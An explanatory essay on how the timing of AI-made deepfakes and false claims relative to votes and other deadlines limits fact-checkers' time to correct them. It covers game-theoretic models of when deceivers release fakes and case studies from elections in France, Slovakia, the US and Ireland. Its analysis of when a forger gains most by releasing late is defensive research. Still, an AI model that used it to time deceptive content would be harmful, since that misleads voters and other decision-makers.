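# The timing of AI-enabled deception and the window for correction

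## What the window for correction is

The window for correction is the time between the release of a false claim and the moment when people act on it and cannot easily undo the act. That moment is the deadline, such as the close of polls, a trade or a bank transfer. A later correction may still clear somebody's name or help convict a forger, but it comes too late for the decision. The problem is much older than AI, but AI has changed the cost and speed of making a convincing false voice, photograph or document, and how fast someone else can check one.

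The false claims that matter most here are deliberate. Their sources range from lone fraudsters to influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a public believes or does. In a late release, a deceiver publishes a claim so close to the deadline that checking is unlikely to finish in time. The standard example is an election. In an early warning about faked video and audio, the Carnegie Endowment (2019) asked readers to imagine the night before a vote and remarked that "the key is in the timing".

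### A fake recording two days before a vote

A hypothetical city elects its mayor on a Sunday, with polls open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. During the week before, someone uses voice-cloning software and a candidate's speeches to make a recording in which she seems to promise a developer the site of the children's hospital. This is the fabrication stage, and the recording is a deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

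The forger posts the recording on Friday at 8 p.m. (release), and listeners forward it between neighbourhood chat groups (spread). At 1 a.m. a campaign volunteer hears it and alerts the local newspaper. This stage is notice, when somebody who can do something about the claim learns that it exists. Checking takes a reporter until 9 p.m. on Saturday, because the developer is travelling and the audio specialist wants the original file. The newspaper publishes its correction at once. Delivery to the people who heard the recording takes another ten hours, and by 7 a.m. on Sunday the article has reached about as many of them as it will before the vote (decision).

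The candidate denied everything at breakfast on Saturday, but she would have denied a genuine recording too. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and argued that it grows as the public learns what deepfakes can do. So a denial alone seldom completes the checking stage.

The stages are less orderly than they look in the list. The recording keeps spreading while the reporter makes calls, and the forger may post a second version on Saturday night, which somebody then has to notice and check. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "verification lag" and draw propagation and verification as separate processes that run side by side. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) borrow the "kill chain", a list of the steps in an attack, from computer security.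 They warn that the stages in their own five-stage version also overlap, repeat and run in parallel, but they keep the list because defenders can use it to see where to step in, and breaking the chain at one stage can be enough.

### The timing condition

Write *r* for the time of release, *T* for the deadline, and *n*, *c* and *d* for the time that notice, checking and delivery take. A correction is in time only if

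*n* + *c* + *d* < *T* − *r*

The left side is the correction delay, the time from the claim's release until the people who saw it can see a correction. The right side is the window. Publication is nearly instant, so it counts here as the start of delivery. In the invented city, the delay is 5 + 20 + 10 = 35 hours and the window is 48, which leaves 13 hours to spare. If the forger had waited until 8 p.m. on Saturday, the same 35-hour delay would have meant the correction reached voters at 7 a.m. on Monday.

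Computer security uses a closely related inequality. The security writer Winn Schwartau judges a defence by whether P > D + R, where P is the time a protective device delays an attacker, D is the time it takes to detect the attack and R is the time it takes to respond. In Schwartau's example, robbers smash the window of a jewellery shop and expect the police two minutes after the alarm. If the glass offers no resistance, P is zero and D + R is 121 seconds, so the robbers have about two minutes before the police arrive. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, turned the idea into a game between attacker and defender and looked for real values. In a public database of breaches, they found 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days.

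A false claim aimed at the public should rarely go unnoticed that long. A data thief benefits from going undetected, but a fake recording has no effect until people hear it, and some of them will know it is false. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's threat analysts, reports that a fake is more likely to meet informed observers on a public platform than by phone or private message, and that people flag imitations of the famous more readily than imitations of private individuals. The deceiver does have one advantage over the jewellery thief, because the shopkeeper chooses how thick the glass is, while the deceiver chooses *r* in *T* − *r*, the voters' nearest equivalent.

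A single deadline is also a simplification, because eight in the evening is the deadline only for the last voter in the queue. Someone who votes when the polls open has a window of 36 hours, and the correction arrives one hour before it closes. Someone who handed in an early ballot at noon on Saturday had 16 hours, and the correction comes 19 hours too late.

*Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (Simpson, Hashemi and Lakshmanan, 2022) mathematically models the window for correction in a social network. Each person has a reaction time, the pause between hearing a claim and committing to it, which may be zero for someone who shares an article without opening it. In the paper's example, a false claim reaches three people at time 1. Their reaction times are 4, 1 and 0, so they commit at times 5, 2 and 1. The truth reaches them at times 6, 2 and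 2, which is soon enough only for the second person.

The model then scores a correction separately for each person. Let *F* be the time at which the false claim arrives, *M* the time at which the truth arrives, and *τ* the reaction time. The correction earns 2 points if it comes early enough for the person to make up their mind before the false claim arrives (*M* < *F* − *τ*), 1 point if the two arrive within *τ* of each other, and 0 points if the truth arrives later than *F* + *τ*. These scores are a modelling choice and measure nothing in themselves. When both versions arrive before the person decides, the model chooses between them by a weighted lottery, so a correction can arrive in time and still fail. For example, if three contacts passed on the falsehood and one passed on the truth, the person adopts the falsehood with probability 3/4.

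### Why a timely correction can fail

Suppose 40,000 people in the city had heard the recording by Sunday morning. The newspaper's article reached 10,000 people, but 4,000 of them had never heard the recording and learned of it from the correction. Two thirds of the other 6,000 believed the article. Although the timing condition held with 13 hours to spare, 36,000 of the 40,000 went into polling day without the correction or without believing it.

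The figures are invented, but researchers describe each of these losses. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, compared the spread of false election stories with the spread of the fact-checks that answered them, and found the three deficiencies named in the title. Gaps in coverage matter because a claim that no fact-checker takes up has, in effect, an infinite correction delay. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* notes that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to the claim, so the people they do reach may be the ones who needed them least.

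Reaching people with a correction may not be enough. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide to answering misinformation, describes a "continued influence effect", in which a false claim often keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have seen and accepted a correction. A voter may agree that the recording was fake and still have a vague suspicion about the candidate and the hospital.

People may see and believe a correction without changing their behaviour. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) reports a simulation that varied how often users passed on corrective tweets. As the rate rose, fewer people saw only the false claim, but the sales index used to represent public disruption also rose. One plausible reason is that people also learn from a correction about the rumour and what their neighbours may be doing because of it. Because this was a simulation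 of buying, it gives little guidance about votes.

### Length, reversibility and reach

The length of the window sets how much time a checker has. The amount of harm from running out of time depends on two other things, which vary widely from case to case.

The length of the window depends partly on whether people can reverse the decision. Nobody can find and remove a voter's secret ballot once it is in the box, but a bank can often stop or recall a transfer until the recipient has moved the money on. The window closes at *T*, when people can no longer easily undo the act, so a recall period moves *T* later and lengthens the window even if nobody checks faster.

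Chesney and Citron define "decisional chokepoints" as "narrow windows of time during which irrevocable decisions are made". Their example outside politics is the draft in professional sport, where teams take turns to pick new players. A rival releases a compromising deepfake of a top prospect just as the draft begins, and cautious teams pick somebody else. By the time everyone doubts the video, those picks are final, and the prospect may have lost millions of dollars.

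The other is reach, the number of people who encounter the false claim during the window. Reach depends partly on the window's length, because a claim needs time to spread. For an election, Chesney and Citron say the danger arises when the fake has enough time to circulate but the victim doesn't have enough time to debunk it. A recording released ten minutes before the polls close is nearly impossible to correct in time, but it is also nearly harmless because hardly anyone who has yet to vote will hear it. With a little more time, its reach can grow quickly. *Why Rumors Spread Fast in Social Networks, and How to Stop It (2023)* simulates a counter-message that starts after a set delay on networks modelled on Facebook and Twitter. The rumour spreads further the later the counter-message starts, but it reaches a large part of the network even when the counter-message starts almost immediately.

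A forged invoice can do harm by deceiving a single person, if that person can authorise payments. Wu and colleagues write that the harm from a fake image also depends on the action it requests, the authority people attribute to the sender, how fast it spreads, and what checks come before anyone acts. For example, a fake payment screenshot costs a company money only if the accounting team accepts it as proof of payment without first checking the transaction records.

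### Before, alongside or after the claim

The newspaper in the invented city was debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have seen or heard it. The timing condition matters so much for debunking because someone must first notice the claim, check it and get the correction to people.

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or about a technique of deception, before they meet it. Most of the work then happens before *r*, when there is no time pressure, but somebody has to guess what is coming. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, distinguishes warnings about an individual false story from warnings about techniques that many false stories share, such as emotional manipulation. The city's election office could not have warned of a recording about a hospital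 site, but it could have warned on Thursday that cloned voices tend to turn up in the last days of a campaign.

Labelling shows a notice about truth or origin alongside the content itself. People who see the content after it is labelled get the notice immediately, but those who saw it earlier get nothing unless the platform contacts them. A label about origin also gives voters less information than they want, because it doesn't indicate whether the content is true. Wu and colleagues cite a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that was accurately labelled as AI-generated. The emergency was still false, and the authorities detained the publisher.

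### Which stages AI can speed up

AI most obviously helps a deceiver by speeding up fabrication. Fabrication happens before release, so it is not part of the timing condition, and faster forging does not by itself shorten the window. But it lets a forger respond to news the same day, or put out a new claim as soon as a checker has dealt with the last one. AI can also help with spread, by writing posts for many accounts and adapting them to different audiences. Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expected language models to make such campaigns easier to scale. Language models could also lengthen *n* because, as the paper points out, they write fresh text each time, so the posts do not repeat one another and the operation may be harder to discover.

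AI can help fact-checkers notice new claims sooner, by scanning public posts, and can speed up much of the checking. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that searches for evidence on a claim, often searches again if the claim is controversial, and returns a verdict. AI can also draft and translate the correction and help a platform match it to copies of the original post. It cannot make an unavailable source reply, or find evidence that does not exist yet when a claim is released. *LiveFact* (2026), a test for AI systems that detect fake news, allows for such missing evidence. Its reviewers may mark a claim as ambiguous at an early date, even if it later proves true, because the confirming evidence had not yet emerged. AI also does not remove the difficulty of getting people to look at the correction and believe it.

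Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI can produce deepfakes but can also strengthen deepfake detection and watermarking. They consider it uncertain whether attack or defence gains more.

A threat model can help make the question manageable by setting out who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where the steps could be stopped. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes several for influence operations, including a ten-step kill chain that researchers at Meta introduced for analysing the campaigns removed from Facebook. Goldstein and colleagues use four steps for a campaign that runs on a language model: someone builds the model, the propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist can distribute the output, and the output affects its target. The propagandist also has to choose when to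 publish, which doesn't require AI.

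## Why a deceiver may hold a false claim until late

Voters' suspicion of late claims can reduce what a forger gains by waiting. Under the timing condition alone, every forger would publish at the last moment when enough people can still hear the claim. But if only forgers published in the last week, voters would learn to ignore that week's revelations, and a forger would gain nothing by waiting. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

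In their 2016 draft, Gratton and colleagues use two cases to illustrate the trade-off in delaying a claim. On 8 September 2004, less than two months before a US presidential election, CBS broadcast a story supported by four documents about George W. Bush's service in the Air National Guard. People soon questioned the documents, and on 20 September CBS reported that its source had lied. The source might have avoided exposure before the vote by waiting until the last days of the campaign, but voters would have been more suspicious of documents that surfaced then. Six days before Russia's presidential election of March 2012, state-controlled Channel One reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin. The channel said it had received the information ten days earlier and didn't explain the delay. Commentators questioned the timing and doubted that the plot was real.

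### The trade-off between credibility and scrutiny

The model has a sender, such as a candidate's opponent, and a receiver, who represents the median voter. The candidate is either fit or unfit for office, and voters start with a prior probability that she is unfit. At a random moment that voters cannot observe, the sender obtains damaging material and knows whether it is true or fake. The sender can release it immediately, release it later or never use it. Once it is released, the public scrutinizes it, and voters learn more the longer they have before the election, which is on a fixed date. The sender's payoff is the probability that voters assign, on that date, to the candidate being unfit.

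Every sender wants to be believed on the day of release. Scrutiny helps a sender with true material and hurts a deceiver, so a deceiver will accept a longer period of it only in exchange for more credibility at the start. Early claims can carry that extra credibility only if deceivers tend to release later than truthful senders do. A truthful sender gains from both the credibility and the scrutiny, and so releases at once. (The model also has equilibria in which nobody releases on certain dates. Gratton and colleagues set these aside with a standard rule about how voters interpret an unexpected release.)

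Late claims keep some credibility because true material sometimes turns up late. A month before the 2016 US election, the *Washington Post* published an 11-year-old video of Donald Trump talking disparagingly about women, and said it had obtained the video only hours earlier. Voters who see a late claim can't tell whether its source has just found it or has been saving it. Deceivers exploit this uncertainty, but each additional late fake makes voters more suspicious of late claims. In equilibrium, voters are just suspicious enough that a deceiver does equally well by releasing a fake late or staying silent, so some never release one.

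### An illustration with two dates

The numbers in this example are invented. A candidate is corrupt with probability 0.5, in which case her opponent's material is true. If she is clean, the opponent is a deceiver and any material is fake. True material comes out early with probability 0.4 and late with probability 0.3. With probability 0.3 it never comes out, because it doesn't reach the opponent before the vote. Checkers expose a fake with probability 0.8 if it comes out early and 0.4 if it comes out late, and they never mistake true material for a fake. Exposure proves the candidate clean, so the deceiver's payoff falls to zero.

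Suppose that a share *x* of deceivers release late and the rest stay silent. All the true late claims survive until election day, along with 60% of the late fakes, so voters believe a surviving late claim with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6*x*). A deceiver gets that payoff only if the fake survives, which happens with probability 0.6. If no claim comes out, voters still suspect the candidate with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 1 − *x*), since an opponent may have found nothing in time. Deceivers are indifferent between the two when

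0.6 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6*x*) = 0.3/(0.3 + 1 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 0.4, which makes both sides equal 1/3. If more than 40% of deceivers released late, late claims would lose so much credibility that a deceiver would do better to stay silent. If fewer did, releasing late would be better than silence. Releasing a fake early is worse than either choice, because even if voters completely trusted early claims, the fake would survive only one time in five, for a payoff of 0.2.

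| What voters see | Share of true material | Share of deceivers | Chance the candidate is clean | Deceiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early claim | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Late claim | 30% | 40% | 57% | 0.33 |
| No claim | 30% | 60% | 67% | 0.33 |

In the model, about 57% of late releases are fake (0.4/0.7), and voters know this. A late claim can still be worth releasing, even though it is more likely false than true, because it hurts the candidate. Immediately after it comes out, voters think she is corrupt with probability 43%, compared with 33% if they had heard nothing.

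If checkers get faster and expose 70% of late fakes instead of 40%, the same calculation gives *x* = 0.15. The share of deceivers who release a fake falls from 40% to 15%, and only a third of late releases are fake. The share of deceivers whose fake reaches election day unexposed falls from 24% to 4.5%. If deceivers had not changed their behaviour, better detection would have reduced that share only to 12%. The rest of the fall comes from deceivers who no longer release a fake. Above about 77% exposure, no deceiver releases one.

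Faster discovery of true material increases the number of fakes. If true material came out early with probability 0.6, late with probability 0.3 and never with probability 0.1, the share of deceivers releasing late would rise from 40% to 70%. Silence would then be strong evidence that the candidate is clean, so a deceiver would lose more by saying nothing.

Gratton and colleagues prove the same two results in a continuous-time version, where true material and proof that a fake is fake each arrive at a constant rate. When voters learn faster, deceivers start releasing later and fewer of them release at all, but when true material arrives faster, they start earlier and more of them release. Either change helps voters and hurts deceivers. In one case the paper plots, true material has a 63% chance of arriving before the vote, and a fake released on the first day has an 86% chance of collapsing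 by then. The formulas imply that no fakes appear in the first 46% of the campaign and that 28% of deceivers release one before the vote.

The closer to the vote a claim is released, the more likely it is at first to be exposed as false before the vote, but this chance later falls. Most early claims are true, and the last ones leave hardly any time for exposure. A low rate of exposure among claims released in the final days is therefore poor evidence that they were honest.

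### When anyone can make a fake at will

In the example, AI would not increase the number of fakes released late in a campaign, even though it makes them easy to produce. If fakes reach deceivers on the same schedule as true material reaches honest opponents, 70% of deceivers have one by the late date, but only 40% of all deceivers release one then. With AI, all of them could have a fake ready on the first day, but the indifference condition would be the same, so 40% would still release late. Voters' suspicion, rather than the supply of fakes, limits how many are released. Gratton and colleagues prove the general result for fakes that become available as early as true material or earlier.

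The supply of fakes matters when they are scarce enough. Suppose only 25% of deceivers could get a convincing forgery in time. All of them would release it late, because that would give them a payoff of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for staying silent. If every deceiver could fabricate at will, the share releasing a late forgery would rise from 25% to 40%. Such scarcity may be more realistic for a local race, where few people could previously have imitated a candidate's voice, than for a presidential campaign with professional staff.

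AI could also change the chance of exposure. If early fakes became good enough that checkers caught fewer than two thirds of them, some deceivers in the example would start releasing their claims early. Even if checkers caught no late fakes, only half of the deceivers would release late, because voters would discount late claims more heavily. The model covers only one sender with one claim. It doesn't cover a forger who can prepare twenty claims and so has less to fear from the exposure of any one of them.

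### The record of US presidential scandals

The model predicts that fake scandals come out later than real ones. To test this, Gratton and colleagues used data from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan on the week in which the *Washington Post* first mentioned each scandal involving a sitting president. They kept only the first terms of the five presidents from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush, all of whom ran for re-election, which left 15 scandals. They then used later news reports, court decisions and books to classify each scandal. They counted a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president, close family or political associates, and as fake if somebody won a libel case over it or if all the politicians involved were eventually cleared of wrongdoing.

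Real scandals were scattered across the four years, while more than half of the fake ones came out in the last three months before the election. If scandals clustered before elections only because voters pay more attention then, real and fake ones should have had similar timing. But this is a weak test because there are only 15 cases. The difference is not statistically significant at conventional levels over the whole term (p = 0.114). It is significant in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), though that result is based on ten scandals.

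The data also cannot show that anyone held a claim back, because they record when a newspaper printed a story, not when its source obtained the material. Some of the "fake" scandals may have been good-faith accusations that later proved unfounded. Rushed research near an election could produce the same pattern without any strategy. The data end in 2008, so they don't show whether AI has changed the pattern.

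The same paper reports a larger test, using companies that sell shares to the public for the first time. These companies can partly choose how long investors have between the announcement and the first day of trading, and the model predicts that weaker companies will allow less time. Gratton and colleagues classified US companies from 1983 to 2016 by whether their shares later beat the market. Among 403 companies judged after five years, the weaker ones chose shorter gaps, as predicted. Among 529 judged after three years, the gaps also differed, but the data were inconsistent with the exact ordering the model predicts. Here too, the weaker companies may have chosen shorter gaps because they needed money quickly.

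### Persuasion fades within days

A deceiver would have a reason to wait even if nobody checked anything, because most political messages quickly stop influencing people. The clearest evidence comes from the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) tested about $2 million of real advertising for the incumbent, Rick Perry. The researchers randomly assigned the start date and volume of television advertising in 18 media markets over three weeks in January, and interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day by telephone. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. The effect on opinion in the following week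 was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the speed of this decay. They matched about 12,000 survey interviews from the two months before the 2000 presidential election to the advertising that had run in each respondent's area, and did the same for 3,002 respondents in the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House. The effect fell by half in about four days in the presidential race and in one to two days in the others. At the presidential rate, an advertisement seen on the Friday before a Tuesday election loses about half its effect by polling day.

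The half-life depends on which curve the researchers fit. For the presidential race, one standard curve gave 2 days and another gave 11. But all the better-fitting curves fell steeply at first, and county election results also showed that recent advertisements had more effect on actual votes. Advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. Hill and colleagues conclude that advertising in the lower races wins votes only temporarily.

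The effect of a forged scandal may last longer than that of a campaign advertisement, however. Hill and colleagues point out that repetition can sustain a short-lived effect, so a fake that stays in the news may keep influencing people. Longer arguments can also have lasting effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading a single opinion article moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. Persuasion by chatbots may also persist, which would give a deceiver less reason to wait. The case for waiting is strongest for a short, shocking clip that people hear once and don't think about much.

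### Voters who do not reason about timing

Hill and colleagues attribute the fast decay to how little thought most people give to political messages. Most people form an opinion of a candidate when they need one, from whatever they happen to remember, and few weigh each message as they hear it and store a revised opinion. The voter in the bombshell model is much more careful, and knows how often true scandals turn up early, notices the date of each claim, and works out how many late ones are likely to be fake.

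If most real voters are not more suspicious of late claims, the main disadvantage of waiting in the model disappears, and the example understates the number of late fakes. Journalists and rival campaigns can prompt some of that suspicion, as the commentators did after the Channel One report, but they need time to reach people, and voters may not trust them. Gratton and colleagues also discuss Nyhan's suggestion that voters who are hostile to a president care less about the evidence for an accusation. They treat this as slower learning, which leads to more fakes in their model.

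Exposure also hurts a deceiver less in practice than in the example, where proof that the claim is fake proves the candidate clean and leaves the deceiver worse off than silence would have. Proof that somebody cloned a candidate's voice doesn't show whether she takes bribes, and some suspicion may remain because of continued influence. A deceiver who loses little by being caught has more reason to release a fake, but also less reason to wait. The model assumes that each additional point of suspicion benefits the sender equally, and Gratton and colleagues note that a deceiver with a strong enough taste for risk may also release early. A campaign that is far behind and needs a large shift in opinion might fit that description.

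### What a deceiver loses by waiting

Early voting reduces the number of voters a late claim can influence. A week before the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 34 million people had already voted (News From The States, *Early voting surges in midterm elections as millions cast their ballots*, 2026). Four days later, the total was 51.3 million (Boggs, *In-person early voting hits record pace for midterms*, 2026), so a deceiver who held a claim for those four days lost the chance to influence about 17 million ballots. On the eve of the election, the total was 52.7 million, well above the previous midterm record of 45.9 million in 2022 (Gooding, *How early voting surged in Senate battlegrounds compared to prior midterms*, 2026).

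These totals probably overstate the loss, because people who vote early have usually made up their minds. Hill and colleagues note that late deciders tend to care less and know less about politics, so the voters a late fake could most easily influence may be the ones who have yet to vote. There may not be many of them, however, and a deceiver who waits until the last weekend still has a much smaller electorate left to influence than ten days earlier.

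A small operation also loses more of its reach by waiting than a large one does. Channel One could reach a national audience in one evening, but an anonymous account depends on other people reposting its recording or a newsroom reporting it. A small operation therefore has to release its claim earlier than a broadcaster to reach the same number of voters, which gives checkers more time.

Late campaign messages of the ordinary kind mostly fail to persuade people. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic estimate the evidence allowed was one in 175. Earlier contact often had an effect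 when measured immediately, averaging about 2 points, but the effect had disappeared by later surveys.

This is hard to reconcile with the last-minute advertising effects that Hill and colleagues found. The experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect because they compare similar voters who did and did not receive a message, whereas Hill and colleagues had to adjust for everything else campaigns were doing at the time. But most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, and Kalla and Broockman say there is less evidence on television and online advertising.

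Kalla and Broockman attribute the near-zero average to party loyalty. By the last weeks, most voters have heard the information they care about, and fewer of them hold views that could pull them away from their party. Messages had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. The average effect for ballot measures was about 3 points. A late fake should therefore be more dangerous in a primary or a referendum than in a general election between two well-known parties.

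Some general-election campaigns find voters who remain persuadable until the end. Working America, the organisation that ran the canvassing studies, ran experiments early in the campaign to find them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting did. A deceiver could try the same method, but would have to start months ahead, and testing the fake itself on voters could expose it.

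We can learn less from the experiments about a sensational forgery than about a late leaflet. They tested messages from real campaigns, which mostly repeated information that voters could already get from the news. Kalla and Broockman explicitly leave out the effects of strategically revealing new information and of changing what the media report. A forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe would be meant to do both. If it had only the average effect of ordinary campaign contact, it would change about 1,300 votes for every million people it reached, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

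## What late fakes have done in elections since 2017

Nobody has run an experiment on a forged scandal released just before a real vote, so the evidence on late fakes comes from individual elections. That evidence is fairly good on how long before the vote each fake appeared and how quickly someone responded to it, but much weaker on whether it changed votes.

The best-known early case, which involved no AI, began on the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, about 47 hours before the last polling stations closed in France's presidential run-off. Anonymous users posted around nine gigabytes of emails and documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted about 47,000 tweets with the hashtag #MacronLeaks in the first three and a half hours. Shortly before midnight, roughly three hours after the links began to circulate, the campaign confirmed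 the theft and said that the leakers had mixed forged documents with real ones.

Nobody could have checked the leak's nine gigabytes before Sunday's vote, and hardly any voter could have read them. The leak had no single shocking claim that people could repeat. It also reached few French voters. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist who analysed about 17 million tweets from the campaign, found that most users who engaged with the leak were foreigners already interested in the American far right. Macron won with 66% of the vote.

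### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a prominent journalist about rigging the vote. Both quickly said it was fake. According to *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), the clip went viral anyway, during a silence period in which the media could not discuss the election. It seems to have circulated widely in Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Fico didn't comment on it, but other prominent politicians shared it.

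Nobody knows how many people heard it, because outsiders cannot count what people forward in private messages. De Nadal and Jančárik therefore distrust the common argument that such fakes matter little because few people see misinformation online. They add that most studies behind that argument cover a small range of countries, and that Slovaks trust the news much less than people in many of those countries.

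Fico's party, Smer, won with 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and newspapers asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

The exit polls are poor evidence for that claim. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, so anyone who changed their vote because of the recording had already done so before the interview. A gap between the exit poll and the count must come from something else, such as who agreed to be interviewed. De Nadal and Jančárik point to distrustful Fico supporters who refused to talk to pollsters, which would have made his party look weaker than it was.

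The size of the margin also counts against the claim. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To produce that lead by switching voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 people, or one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters. To produce it by persuading them to stay at home, it would have had to keep back more than one in five. Even if every Slovak voter had heard the clip, it would have changed fewer than 4,000 votes at the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for late canvassing and leaflets. A fake confession of election fraud could be far more persuasive than a leaflet, but it would have to be dozens of times more persuasive to account for the result.

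Fico's victory has other explanations. De Nadal and Jančárik describe more than a decade of pro-Kremlin campaigns in Slovakia, an old cultural attachment to Russia, and growing fatigue with the war in Ukraine and with its refugees. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

That last figure could support either side of the dispute. People who already thought elections were rigged would have found the recording easy to believe. But many of them must have already disliked Šimečka, so believing it would not have changed their vote. The people whose votes it could change were Šimečka's wavering supporters, and a clip that spread through pro-Fico channels was unlikely to reach them.

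De Nadal and Jančárik call the story of a deepfake deciding the election "reductive", but they do not conclude that the recording had no effect, and they warn that playing down such threats is as dangerous as exaggerating them. Progressive Slovakia may have lost some votes because of the recording. Nothing published shows that it lost the election because of it, and the arithmetic makes that unlikely.

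### Fakes that somebody could refute at once

Like the mayoral candidate in the invented city, Šimečka could not settle the matter with a denial. A claim can be checked much faster when one person or office plainly knows whether it is true, and three later fakes made claims of this kind.

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls that used a cloned voice of Joe Biden. The voice told Democrats to save their vote for November, according to Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*. The state attorney general later estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden's name was not on the ballot, and the caller had faked the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from the treasurer of a committee asking Democrats to write him in. Suspicious voters could therefore call her back, and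 she knew at once that the call was fake. The attorney general's office issued a public warning on Monday, the day before the vote.

Biden won by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if all 25,000 recipients of the call had been supporters who then stayed home. The number who did stay home is unknown. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* notes that the trick only worked on people who believed the president was calling them in person to ask them not to vote. The Democratic consultant who commissioned the call said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

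On 24 October 2024, 12 days before the US presidential election, a video on X appeared to show somebody in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. It drew hundreds of thousands of views. The county's election board knew what its ballots and envelopes looked like, and it announced within hours that those in the video were fake. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russia the next day. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) links it to Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation that stages videos with actors and spreads their claims through influencers.

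The ballot video accused no candidate, and a claim like that may matter after polling day, when the losing side decides whether to accept the result. Trump won Pennsylvania, so his supporters had little reason to bring the video up again. If he had narrowly lost, the debunked clip might have circulated for weeks as proof of fraud.

In Ireland, a fabricated news bulletin appeared on Facebook on 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election. It seemed to show the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal. By the next day, Connolly had publicly called it an attempt to mislead voters, and Meta, Facebook's owner, had removed it. Press reports put its reach in the tens of thousands. Voters could rely on Connolly's denial because the decision to stay in the race was hers. She won with 63% of the valid vote.

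### The Texas videos of October 2026

Nobody has such authority over an accusation about private conduct. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a user on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a supposed former student confessing to the camera. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the footage.

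According to NPR, the account that posted the videos was a month old and had few followers. Its profile gave a location in the United States, but X had publicly flagged that the user might be hiding their real location. A network of 15 accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, identified those accounts as bots.

The large audience came about 12 hours after the release, when three accounts with many followers shared one of the videos in new posts. All three had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories, according to researchers, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other users then pasted these posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the two videos within 24 hours.

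By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the owners of the other two had taken down their posts. But on the following Tuesday, a week after the release, the Associated Press still found copies online, some with hundreds of shares.

The 12 hours before the large accounts got involved were probably the easiest time to stop the videos. Only a new account and 15 bots had posted them, and people who had followed Storm-1516 before could recognise its methods. Once the three large accounts had shared the video, containing it meant dealing with hundreds of thousands of viewers and an unknown number of copies. Suspending the accounts limited further spread but did not inform people who had already watched the video, so their correction delay continued.

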